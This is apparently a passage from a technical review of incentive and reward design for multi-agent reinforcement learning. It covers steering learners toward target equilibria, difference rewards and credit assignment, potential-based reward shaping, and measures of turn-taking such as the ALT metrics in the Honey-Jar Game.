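Two agents played a stag hunt in which Stag was the better choice only if the other agent played it more than two thirds of the time. They started with 40% and 30% probabilities of playing Stag, and four observations were enough to steer them to it. Across 100 starting points, their final probabilities of playing Stag were within about 0.0002 of the target on average, at a control cost of 50. Two standard methods of fitting dynamics missed the target by 0.66 and 0.78, with control costs more than 20 times as high. The advantage was smaller in matching pennies, a zero-sum game where the agents' behaviour tends to cycle.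 The average error was about 0.10, compared with about 0.20 for the better alternative.

Both approaches require the designer to observe more than it often can. In these experiments, the designer saw the agents' probabilities (or, in the test with ten agents, their learning rates), but a real designer may see only their actions. Huang and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a grid version of the stag hunt, where agents used neural networks with thousands of parameters. A steering strategy that received only the agents' recent moves still led them to hunt the stag, but the designer had trained it using knowledge of how the agents learn.

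### Learning preferences and steering at the same time

In some papers from 2026, the designer learns what the agents want while steering them. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the designer estimates the agents' private costs and switches between incentives to balance learning against steering. The designer's regret is how much worse the agents' behaviour is than it would have been if the designer had known their preferences, and the average regret shrinks to zero.

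*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear games with any number of agents. It assumes diagonal strict convexity, a condition on the agents' costs that guarantees a single equilibrium. Under this condition, a payment that rises or falls in proportion to an agent's own action is enough to bring about the best joint behaviour. The agents' responses are also easier to interpret, since a given incentive can lead to only one outcome. The theory does not cover Stag and Hare, which has several equilibria.

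*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which actions also change a shared state. The state changes linearly, and an agent's cost depends on the squares of its actions and of the state's distance from where the agent wants it. In the paper's simulation, three countries reduce pollution in two shared bodies of water. A planner who doesn't know the countries' priorities sets taxes and subsidies each season, observes the results with some noise, and updates its estimates.

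If the planner used only its best current estimate, its learning could stall. Once the payments settle, the countries keep responding in much the same way, and the planner learns little about how they would respond to other payments. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore add random changes to the payments and gradually reduce their size. In the simulation, the estimates improved steadily with these changes but stopped improving at a much larger error without them.

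The planner still has to know how actions affect pollution and how noisy its observations are, and it must observe both the state and the actions. The theory also assumes that the countries play the exact equilibrium in every season, so the planner learns their preferences but doesn't have to deal with countries that are still learning. This is a stronger assumption than Zhang, Chen and colleagues make.

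### Payments for harm that an agent ignores

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, allows both sides to learn, but with only one agent. The agent's actions have an externality, an effect on the designer that the agent's own reward leaves out. For each state s and action a, the smallest payment that makes the agent willing to choose a is

τ(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

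where Q is the agent's long-run reward from an action if it behaves optimally afterwards. The designer estimates these payments by offering fixed amounts over long batches of episodes and counting how often the agent takes the action. It then uses a learning algorithm of its own to decide which actions to pay for. Under the theorem's assumptions, average total welfare approaches the best possible level.

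The designer must observe states and actions, and the agent must visit every state often enough in each batch. The agent's total regret must also grow more slowly than the number of episodes. As stated, this regret condition applies to the whole run rather than each batch, so it doesn't clearly exclude the agent with saved-up negative regret that defeats a simple search. The simulation doesn't resolve this, because it tests only a fixed subsidy for a Q-learning agent that can take a detour to reduce pollution. The subsidy raised welfare and reduced pollution, but the designer did not have to estimate any payments.

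### Better search, but with known preferences

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) improves the search for good incentives, but the designer must still know every agent's decision problem. It uses bilevel optimisation, which solves one problem inside another. The designer chooses payments, and each agent chooses its best policy given those payments. In its model, the agents can't affect one another, and an agent that is indifferent between policies chooses the one the designer prefers.

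Even then, the algorithm guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. In one of their examples, the designer earns 5 if one of two agents goes where it wants and 6 if both do. The first agent requires a payment of 1 and the second a payment of 2. The designer does best by paying only the first, which leaves it with 4. But a designer who starts by paying nothing stays at 0, because a slight increase changes nobody's behaviour unless the payment reaches 1. In their experiment with two robots on a grid, the designer's final score was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on which policies the search started from.

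*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a neural network to propose incentives for a whole class of games. A second network predicts the resulting equilibrium. Its output changes smoothly with the payoffs, so the first network can learn which changes to the incentives would help. A single network handles games with 2 to 16 actions per agent. In one task, the designer writes contracts for agents whose actions it can't see. But the designer must know the agents' costs and how likely each joint action is to produce each result, and it assumes that the agents play the most random correlated equilibrium.

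The prediction network also overestimated the benefit of the proposed contracts. It predicted that they would raise the designer's average payoff by 0.25, but the gain computed with an exact solver was only 0.05. The share of contracts that did no harm was 52%, compared with a predicted 79%. With coarse correlated equilibria, the gap in payoff was smaller, with a predicted gain of 0.33 and an exact gain of 0.20. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the network proposing the contracts learned to exploit errors in the prediction network.

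### The cost of probing

Test payments cost money, and they also change the agents, which learn from them as they would from any other payment. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' analysis, the designer faces a direct trade-off. If probing fades quickly, the estimates stay poor for longer, but if it fades slowly, the probing itself keeps the agents away from the best outcome. The best balance depends on n, the number of quantities that describe the shared state. The bound on the average shortfall after H seasons then shrinks roughly like

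H^(−1/(2n + 1)).

Reducing this bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many seasons with one quantity and 100,000 times as many with two, as in the pollution example. This is an upper bound, and careful probing can take far fewer steps when the designer already knows a lot, as the 30-step identification of ten agents shows. In the pollution simulation, the probing faded so slowly that it would still have 81% of its original strength after 1,000 seasons, or 83 years if each season lasts a month.

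### If the agents change while the designer studies them

Preferences are unlikely to stay fixed over such long periods, but all of these guarantees require something to stay the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let agents change their learning algorithms freely as long as their regret stays low, but the utilities must not change. If the difference in utility between two actions were 0.6 for the first half of the experiment and 0.2 for the second, an estimate from the average payments would at best be about 0.4, which is wrong for both halves.

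Methods that estimate a learning rule have the opposite weakness, because the estimate can go out of date. Many training programs lower the learning rate over time. If the agents' rate fell from 1.0 to 0.7 after the designer had identified them as fast learners, the designer would still be using the strategy for fast learners, which succeeded only 13% of the time against slow ones. A late change would do less damage. Frequent replanning helps because the designer sees where the agents are before each payment, but the designer still predicts their next move from the old model unless it also collects new data and refits the model.

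Old data can slow the correction. The estimator in the pollution example keeps the evidence from every past season, so if a country's priorities changed after 1,000 seasons, the new evidence could take roughly another 1,000 to carry as much weight as the old. A designer could discard old observations, but would then have fewer to learn from and would need to probe more. If the agents never stop changing, the designer can't stop probing, and the average cost of probing no longer shrinks to zero.

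## If the designer writes every reward, how should credit be divided among the agents?

A designer who writes every reward doesn't have to find out what the agents want. Suppose the group serves one goal, such as delivering a firm's parcels, and the designer can score its performance. The agents still learn separately, so the designer has to turn one team score into a reward for each agent. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It covers both which agents and which of their earlier actions deserve credit for a result.

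### Team score or local success

The simplest solution is to give every agent the team score. This aligns the agents' interests, but each agent's own contribution becomes harder for it to detect as the team grows.

Suppose every agent's reward is the team score. An agent adds 1 to the score by working and nothing by idling, and all agents start by choosing at random. Working raises an agent's reward by 1 on average, but the reward also varies with the other agents' choices. With n agents, the standard deviation of this noise is √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 in a team of five and 5 in a team of 101. An agent has to try each action about 2(n − 1) times before the average gain from working is twice its standard error. That is 8 times in the team of five and 200 times in the team of 101. An agent rewarded only for its own work would need to try each action once.

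The problem is much worse if the team scores only when every agent chooses correctly. If each of n agents picks at random between a right and a wrong action, the team scores once in 2ⁿ attempts, or about once in a thousand for ten agents and once in a million for twenty.

The team score also rewards an agent whose teammates do all the work. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) notes that this can produce "lazy" agents. Individual rewards can prevent this laziness, but they may draw agents away from the team's goal.

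Suppose a firm has eight vans that each choose between a main road and a back road. The back road always takes 10 minutes. The main road takes one minute for each van on it, so five vans take 5 minutes each. If each van is rewarded only for its own speed, all eight choose the main road, because it never takes more than 8 minutes, and their trips take 64 minutes in total. If three of them took the back road, the total would be 5 × 5 + 3 × 10 = 55 minutes. Each van on the main road delays every other van there, but its reward doesn't include that delay.

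### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team score minus what the score would have been without the agent. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, call it the marginal contribution. In the example, the team score is minus the total number of minutes. If k vans use the main road, removing one of them saves

k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1

minutes. This consists of the van's own k minutes and one minute for each of the k − 1 others. Removing a van from the back road saves 10 minutes.

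| Vans on the main road | Minutes for each van there | Minutes that one van there adds to the total | Total for all eight vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 55 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 56 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 64 |

A van on the main road now gets a reward of −(2k − 1), and a van on the back road gets −10. The best split is five vans on the main road and three on the back road. The five each get −9, so they prefer to stay. A sixth van on the main road would get −11, so the other three stay on the back road.

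Giving every agent the team score would have led to the same split. The difference reward subtracts the score the team would get without the agent, which the agent's own choice can't affect. When an agent switches actions, its difference reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team score, so the two rewards have the same equilibria. Both also make the game a potential game, so agents that take turns switching to a better action eventually settle.

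The advantage of the difference reward is that it is less noisy than the team score. If the other seven vans choose at random, the main road is better by 2 on average under either reward, but a van needs four times as many trials to detect this equally reliably with the team score. If the firm had 100 such groups of eight on separate roads and gave every van the total for all of them, a van would need about 430 times as many trials as with the difference reward. The difference reward leaves out the other 99 groups because they would have taken just as long without the van.

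To compute it, the designer has to know how the team score depends on the agents' actions, and enough about those actions to work out what the score would have been without each agent. In the example, the number of vans on the main road is enough. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) object in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that methods of this kind require the reward function or the joint action, which are often unavailable. In a task with many steps, the designer also has to predict how the other agents would have acted if one agent had been absent, which usually requires a simulator.

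### What local rewards can guarantee

Difference rewards have the same equilibria as the team score, including the bad ones. Suppose two robots guard sites, and the team score is the total value of the sites with at least one robot. The first robot can guard site P, worth 101, or site Q, worth 100. The second can guard P or site R, worth 1. If the first is at P and the second at R, the score is 102. This is an equilibrium because the score would fall to 101 if either robot switched sites alone, even though it would rise to 201 if both switched.

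This is a covering problem. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies reward rules that use only local information. Each agent's reward is the value of its site times a fraction f(j), where j is the number of agents there. The designer must choose the fractions before knowing the sites, their values or which agents can reach them. The difference reward has f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for j > 1, since a second agent at a site adds nothing. Equal sharing has f(j) = 1/j.

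Gairing found the fractions that give the best guarantee at the worst equilibrium. If up to ten agents can choose the same site, each agent there gets the site's full value when alone, 0.418 of it when two share the site, 0.254 when three do, and so on. In the example, the second robot now earns 42 at P alongside the first, so it leaves R for P. The first robot's reward at P then falls from 101 to 42, so it moves to Q, which produces the best outcome.

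With no limit on the number of agents, Gairing's rule guarantees that every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score. No other local rule of this type guarantees more. The same limit applies to fast centralised algorithms, even when all agents have the same options, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The rule's drawback is that it rewards duplication. Suppose the first robot can guard site A, worth 100, or site B, worth 30, while the second can guard only A. The best score is 130, with one robot at each site. But the first robot earns 41.8 for joining the second at A and only 30 for guarding B, so the best outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Both robots guard A, and the score is 100. With difference rewards, the first robot would earn nothing for joining the second at A, so it would guard B.

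Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If a local rule guarantees more than half of the optimum at the worst equilibrium, then in some problems even the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum. By their formula, a rule that guarantees 60% at the worst equilibrium can guarantee at most 75% at the best one. The table gives the guarantees for an unlimited number of agents.

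| Reward rule | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Team score for everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Difference reward | 50% | 100% |
| Equal sharing | 50% | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |
| Switching between Gairing's rule and the difference reward | 63% | 100% |

The rule in the last row requires more information. Each agent is linked to others through the sites they could take over from one another, and it learns the value of the best unguarded site that any agent in this group could reach. If its own best unguarded site is at least that valuable, it receives the difference reward. Otherwise, it receives a reward under Gairing's rule. So the trade-off results from what the agents know, and a designer can avoid it by passing this value around the group.

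The better rule also depends on how the agents learn. A designer who expects them to find the best equilibrium should use difference rewards, while one who can't predict where they will settle has reason to prefer Gairing's rule.

These are guarantees for the worst possible problem, and typical results are better. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of success, and they found the worst equilibrium of each problem by exhaustive search. The rule with the best guarantee, 69% in this setting, never achieved less than 80% of the optimum. Difference rewards, with a guarantee of 56%, never achieved less than 71%. In the first part of the same work, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden showed that designers can find the best rule for problems like this with a linear program.

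The guarantees are much weaker when agents need each other. If j agents at a site produce j² times what one agent would, equal sharing gives the best guarantee, but with n agents that guarantee is only 1/n of the optimum, or 5% for 20 agents. As in Stag and Hare, agents can be stuck working separately because no agent gains by moving first.

### Rewards for progress

A reward can also go to the right agent too late for the agent to learn which of its actions earned it. The designer can add smaller rewards for progress along the way, but agents may learn to collect these instead of finishing the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding

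F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state, higher for states that seem closer to success. (It has nothing to do with potential games.) The discount factor γ is the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later, so a reward two steps later has weight γ².

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the added rewards are worth

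[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for the states in between cancel, however many steps there are. If the task ends at s₃ and the designer gives s₃ a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every way of doing the task gains or loses the same amount.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to groups. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the value of all of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. The stochastic game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria, whether one agent or all of them receive shaping.

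But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent begins by choosing between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch always gives a reward of 9. On the risky branch, both agents choose between two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Matching on the risky branch is the best equilibrium, but the safe branch is an equilibrium too. The risky branch is better only if the agents match more than 95% of the time, so agents that are still choosing at random have good reason to avoid it.

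Devlin and Kudenko's helpful potential was 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 after a match and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, and counting the end of the game as 0, the added rewards are:

| Path | Reward in the game | Added at each move | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky branch, match | 10 | 5, 5, −15 | −5 |
| Risky branch, mismatch | −10 | 5, −10, 0 | −5 |
| Safe branch | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5 |

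The totals are equal, but agents that match get the positive rewards first and the negative one last. Devlin and Kudenko also tried a misleading potential, which gave the 15 to the state after a mismatch. They ran pairs of Q-learners 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

Without shaping, the agents learned the best equilibrium 72% of the time. They learned it every time with the helpful potential and never with the misleading one. The misled agents settled on the safe branch after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. They still didn't learn to mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium.

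In a further test, the designer's extra rewards were not potential-based. The agents received an extra 10 for entering the risky branch and an extra 30 for a mismatch, so mismatching gave a total reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and matching gave 10 + 10 = 20. These agents did learn to mismatch.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that if the added reward depends only on the states before and after a move, only potential-based shaping is safe in every game. The proof uses a game in which one agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through a middle state. If the shaping isn't potential-based, its total can differ between the two routes. If it adds 2 more on the detour, for example, Lu and colleagues set the game's own reward to half that gap, 1, for the direct route and 0 for the detour.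 The direct route is then better by 1 without shaping, but the detour is better by 1 with it. Other shaping may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to check.

Potential-based shaping can therefore influence which equilibrium the agents reach, but it can't create a new one. If the target behaviour isn't already an equilibrium, the designer needs rewards that can change the equilibria, such as the payments for particular actions described in earlier sections. This limit matters less when every agent receives the team score, because the best joint behaviour is then always an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it.

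Shaping also has no effect on the choice between Stag and Hare in a game with a single state, because it adds the same amount, γΦ − Φ, to the reward for either action. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that, for Q-learners, shaping is equivalent to raising all the initial estimates for each state by that state's potential. This changes how attractive it is to move to one state rather than another, but not how the actions within a single state compare.

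### Guidance that conflicts

A potential can be based on a plan, rising with each step completed. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents collecting six flags in a building with seven rooms. When both had reached the exit, each received a reward of 100 for every flag the team had collected, discounted by the time they took. Some pairs received shaping from a joint plan that divided the flags between them. In other pairs, each agent received shaping from its own plan, made as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags.

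All the agents with shaping did better than those without it, and joint plans worked best. With individual plans, one agent typically gave up its shaping rewards and went straight to the exit while the other collected all six flags, which took longer than with joint plans.

Devlin and Kudenko tried to get the idle agent to take part by making the rewards competitive. Both agents then collected flags, but each left after two or three because the next flag in its plan was often gone. The change made every kind of team perform worse, including teams with joint plans.

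Starting the agents with very high estimates helped because it made them try more alternatives before settling. But with twelve flags, this took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run. Plans with less overlap also helped, though drawing them up requires some coordination in advance. With twelve flags and a third agent starting in the middle, the agents usually divided the work themselves even with individual plans, because fewer flags were roughly the same distance from two agents.

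Individual plans failed partly because they gave both agents the same job. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues let agents develop different rewards for different roles. The team score still measures success, but each agent acts on its own guidance reward, which it adjusts during the task to improve that score. In one of their games, a shelter breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step, and food appears at the end of one of five corridors. Two agents do best if one repairs the shelter while the other gathers food. Agents that learned their own guidance rewards specialised more effectively than agents that shared one reward, whether the designer supplied it or the agents learned it. They also outperformed agents that acted directly on the team score, even after Liu and colleagues accounted for the computing time spent learning rewards.

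These agents planned with an accurate model of their surroundings, which many independent learners can't do. But the result shows that the team score isn't always the best reward for pursuing the team's goal. An agent that has limited computing time and can't predict its partner exactly may do better with a narrower task.

Imperfect guidance can also be kept separate from the real goal. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, trained three simulated soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the agents were rewarded too rarely to learn a good strategy. Adding a reward for damaging the enemy gave them more to learn from, but it didn't reward survival, and they won only about half of their battles. In the proposed method, each agent learns a separate policy for each reward, and a controller trained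 only on the reward for winning chooses which policy to use. These agents won almost every battle. The method doesn't require a carefully designed potential, but the agents share information during training, so they are not fully independent learners.

### Hidden gifts

Credit assignment can still fail in very small tasks. Malenfant and Richards placed two agents on a four-by-four grid with a single key and a locked door for each agent. An agent receives a reward for opening its own door, and if both doors are open, both agents receive a further reward equal to the two door rewards combined. To earn this further reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the squares around them, and one that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

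They tested policy-gradient agents, which directly adjust the probabilities of their actions, and eight more elaborate methods, several of them designed for credit assignment in teams. After 10,000 episodes, with 32 copies of the task running in parallel, the agents trained by each method opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With most of the team methods, the agents had stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

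Showing each agent its own previous action did help. The ordinary policy-gradient agents then learned to share the key, though their success varied widely, while the more elaborate methods still failed. The previous action probably helped because an agent can't connect the final reward with dropping the key if it has no record of having dropped it. Agents did about as well when shown their last eight actions as when shown only one, but success fell almost to zero when Malenfant and Richards shuffled the eight.

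They also changed the rewards of the policy-gradient agents that could see their previous action:

| Reward | Effect on opening both doors |
|---|---|
| Own door only | Agents stopped succeeding |
| Both doors only | Success fell severely |
| Usual rewards plus a bonus for dropping the key after using it | Agents learned faster but still struggled |
| Usual rewards plus a penalty for keeping the key after using it | Agents tended to avoid the key |

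So the agents needed both the local reward and the team reward. Without the reward for its own door, an agent learns nothing from using the key until its partner has learned to use it too. The bonus is close to ideal guidance because it rewards exactly the action the agents fail to learn, but a designer can offer it only after working out what that action is. The penalty was meant to encourage the same action, but an agent can also avoid it by never picking up the key.

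Malenfant and Richards made success more consistent by changing the learning rule instead of the reward. They added a correction to each policy-gradient agent's updates to account for the reward for both doors depending on a partner who is also learning. The correction requires the designer to separate the team reward from the individual ones, but an agent can compute it without access to its partner's policy. A designer can use this method when building the agents, but not when they can only set the rewards.

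Difference rewards would give a stronger incentive to share the key. Suppose each door is worth 1, so opening both gives each agent a further 2. The first agent then earns 3 if it shares the key and both doors open, and 1 if it keeps the key. The team earns 6 in the first case and 1 in the second. Without the first agent, the second would open its own door and earn 1. The first agent's difference reward is therefore 6 − 1 = 5 for sharing the key and 1 − 1 = 0 for keeping it, so the gain from sharing rises from 2 to 5.

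The designer would have to know that the second agent could find the key and use it, which isn't true early in training. COMA, one of the methods that failed, tries to get around this by learning to estimate how the team would have done if an agent had acted differently. In this task its estimates became unstable, and its agents never learned to open both doors. Even an exact difference reward would arrive many steps after the agent dropped the key, so the agent would still need some memory of dropping it.

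## How can one tell whether agents have learned the desired joint behaviour?

In the hidden-gift task, success is easy to recognise, because either both doors are open or they aren't. It is harder to recognise when the target is a pattern over time, such as two agents taking turns with a resource that only one can use at once. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each round in which it holds the resource. Three pairs of agents might produce these records over eight rounds:

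| Holder in each round | A's total | B's total | Times the holder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| ABBAABBA | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AAAABBBB | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each pair earns 8 and splits it equally, but only the first pair alternates every round. In the third pair, B waits four rounds for its first turn, and with the same pattern over 1,000 rounds, it would wait 500. A designer who records only the rewards can't tell these pairs apart.

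Looking at each agent's actions separately isn't enough either. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play several ten-round games. In one game, an agent earns 5 for playing B against A and 1 for playing A against B. Each earns 3 if both play A and nothing if both play B. In 583 of 600 pairs of one model playing without communication, both agents switched actions every round. Either agent's record alone would look like perfect turn-taking, which pays each agent 3 per round on average. But in 88% of those pairs, the agents switched in step, both playing A and then both playing B, which pays an average of only 1.5.

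### Turns at different time scales

In *A Simple Metric for Turn-Taking in Emergent Communication*, Raffensperger, Webb and colleagues (2011) proposed a measure of how much agents take turns using a shared resource. It gives a value at a particular time for a particular time scale, which they call the resolution.

The time scale matters because the same record can look orderly at some scales but not others. If the pattern AABB repeats, one agent holds both rounds in half of all two-round windows, but each agent holds two rounds in every four-round window. If AAAABBBB repeats, the shares are equal in every eight-round window but in only a quarter of four-round windows. Whether such a pattern is good enough depends on how long an agent can wait.

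A designer also has to know how much turn-taking would appear by chance. Suppose two agents each try to use the resource in a random half of all rounds, independently of each other. Each then has the resource to itself in a quarter of all rounds. In one out of eight pairs of consecutive rounds, one agent has it alone and then the other does, which looks like a handover even though the agents aren't coordinating. Raffensperger and colleagues therefore analysed the apparent turn-taking between independent random agents. They also used their measure to reinterpret earlier experiments in which agents had developed their own ways of communicating, and to analyse a recorded human conversation.

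With such a measure, a designer can compare reward functions by the behaviour they produce, as Raffensperger did with his pairs of Q-learners. He also developed predictors from the Nash equilibria of their games, which he called medium access games, and these correctly predicted which reward functions would lead to turn-taking. Learners don't always reach an equilibrium, but with a predictor a designer can still avoid training agents under every candidate reward. Raffensperger built on this result in his method for constructing rewards with a chosen unique equilibrium.

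A reward for success doesn't reliably produce turn-taking, even where turn-taking helps. In *Neural Agents Struggle to Take Turns in Bidirectional Emergent Communication*, Taillandier, Hupkes and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to exchange information over a channel where talking at the same time hindered communication. The agents didn't systematically learn to take turns, although those that did performed better. Agents that had to take turns could also learn the task faster.

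### The Honey-Jar Game

With more than two agents, there are more ways to fall short of taking turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to ten in the Honey-Jar Game. Each agent starts two steps from a jar of honey and in each round either moves one step closer or stays. The episode ends when any agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all of the n agents arrive together, each of them earns 100/n in the main version of the game. If all n arrive together, nobody earns anything. Agents that don't arrive also earn nothing.

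The target is Perfect Alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. Three agents could achieve it with ABCABC or any other repeated order.

To measure how close a group comes, Papadopoulos and colleagues use six alternation measures, or ALT, which Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla (2021) had introduced in *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking*. Each measure scores every window of n consecutive episodes and averages the scores, so Perfect Alternation gets 1. Within a window, let f be the number of different agents that reach the jar, and t the total number of arrivals, counting everyone in a tie. Let w be the number of episodes with a sole winner, and g the number of agents with exactly one sole win. The main measures are:

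| Measure | Score for a window |
|---|---|
| FALT | f/t |
| EALT | wf/n² |
| AALT | g/t |
| CALT | (f/t)² × s |

The factor s in CALT is 1 if every episode has a single winner, and it falls with each extra arrival in a tie. If Yₖ agents arrive in episode k, s is the sum of n − Yₖ over the window, divided by n(n − 1). The other two measures square the window scores of FALT and EALT.

With two agents, a window has two episodes. If the winner changes, the window gets 1 on every measure. If the same agent wins twice, then f = 1, t = 2, w = 2 and g = 0, so the window gets 0.25 on CALT, 0.5 on EALT and 0 on AALT. The three records from the start of this section, along with the average result of tossing a coin for each round, then compare as follows:

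| Record | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| AAAABBBB | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Coin toss | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A CALT of 0.68 might pass for a partial success, but it is barely better than a coin toss.

### Learners that do worse than chance

In the Honey-Jar Game, the baseline is a group whose members move or stay at random. Two such agents collect 82% of the available reward and earn nearly equal totals, but their CALT is only 0.49. A probability calculation gives about the same value, so the baseline isn't an accident of the simulation. With ten agents, CALT falls to 0.11 because most episodes end in ties.

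Papadopoulos and colleagues compared this baseline with independent Q-learners, which trained for 1,000 episodes in pairs and for up to 385,281 in groups of ten. Some agents saw only everyone's current position, while others also remembered who had won the previous episode. The table gives the learners' EALT, with the change from the random baseline in brackets.

| Agents | Random | Q-learners without memory | Q-learners with memory |
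|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 (−20%) | 0.51 (−21%) |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 (−63%) | 0.20 (−63%) |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.09 (−79%) | 0.10 (−76%) |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.03 (−88%) | 0.11 (−57%) |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 (−92%) | 0.17 (−10%) |

The percentages compare the learners with random agents, not with Perfect Alternation. Ten learners without memory score 92% less than ten random agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues also divide the same shortfall by the distance from the random score to a perfect one, which gives −21%, because random agents score close to the minimum. Groups of ten do worst by the first calculation, but groups of three do worst by the second.

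The benefit of memory also depends on the measure. Ten agents with memory score only 10% below chance on EALT but 57% below chance on CALT, which penalises ties more heavily.

Learners can share rewards more equally than random agents and still have a lower CALT. For eight learners without memory, reward fairness, which is 1 when all totals are equal, was 0.993, compared with 0.893 for random agents, but their CALT was 0.025, compared with 0.147. Sole wins had become rare, and the learners could still earn similar totals from ties. Total reward would have been a better warning in this version of the game, as long as the designer compared it with that of random agents. Three learners collected 52% of the available reward, compared with 87% for three random agents, and learners collected less than random agents at every group size.

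### What the agents could have learned

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that Q-learners need not do worse than chance, since Perfect Alternation is a deterministic policy that both kinds of agent could represent. This is true of the agents with memory. They could fix an order, with each going for the jar only when the agent before it had won the last episode.

Once agents without memory have stopped learning and exploring, the same ones reach the jar every time, because every episode starts from the same positions. EALT is then 1/n if there is a sole winner and 0 if there is a tie. The highest possible score is therefore 0.5 with two agents and 0.1 with ten, and it is below the random baseline at every group size tested. Much of the deficit without memory may come from what the agents can observe rather than from the reward function. Agents using a more powerful learner, a deep Q-network,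 scored about the same as the ordinary Q-learners, but they also saw only positions, so the test doesn't settle the matter.

The agents with memory, which are the fairer test, also did worse than chance on all the main measures. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily learn to let another win when its own turn comes several episodes later, especially while the others are changing their behaviour too. In one version with memory, CALT rose early in training, then fell below the random baseline as the agents explored less. These experiments used one game and one set of learning parameters, so other independent learners might do better. Some human pairs have come close to perfect alternation in a related two-player game.

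### Ranking partial successes

Agents often get only part of the way to the target, so a designer has to decide which partial successes are better. A CALT score can be interpreted as an equivalent number of perfectly rotating agents. If x of n agents rotate perfectly and the rest never reach the jar, then f = x, t = n and s = 1, so CALT is (x/n)². Multiplying n by the square root of CALT therefore gives the equivalent number for any score. The ten learners with memory were equivalent to 2.2 rotating agents, fewer than the 3.3 for ten random agents.

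But groups that behave very differently can have similar scores. Suppose that in one group of three agents, A and B take turns winning and C never wins. In another, A wins alone twice, then B and C tie, and this pattern repeats.

| | A and B alternate | A wins twice, then B and C tie |
|---|---|---|
| EALT | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CALT | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| AALT | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average reward per episode (A, B, C) | 50, 50, 0 | 67, 11, 11 |

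The two groups score equally on EALT, the second scores slightly better on CALT, and the first scores clearly better on AALT. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to shut one agent out completely or to let one agent take most of the reward.

Some aims need to be measured separately. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), group members take turns cleaning a river. One measure is 0 if a single member takes every turn and 1 if the whole group rotates. Another tracks how evenly the group spreads its work over time. A group that rotates perfectly but does all its cleaning in one burst would score high on the first measure but low on the second.

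### When the measure becomes the target

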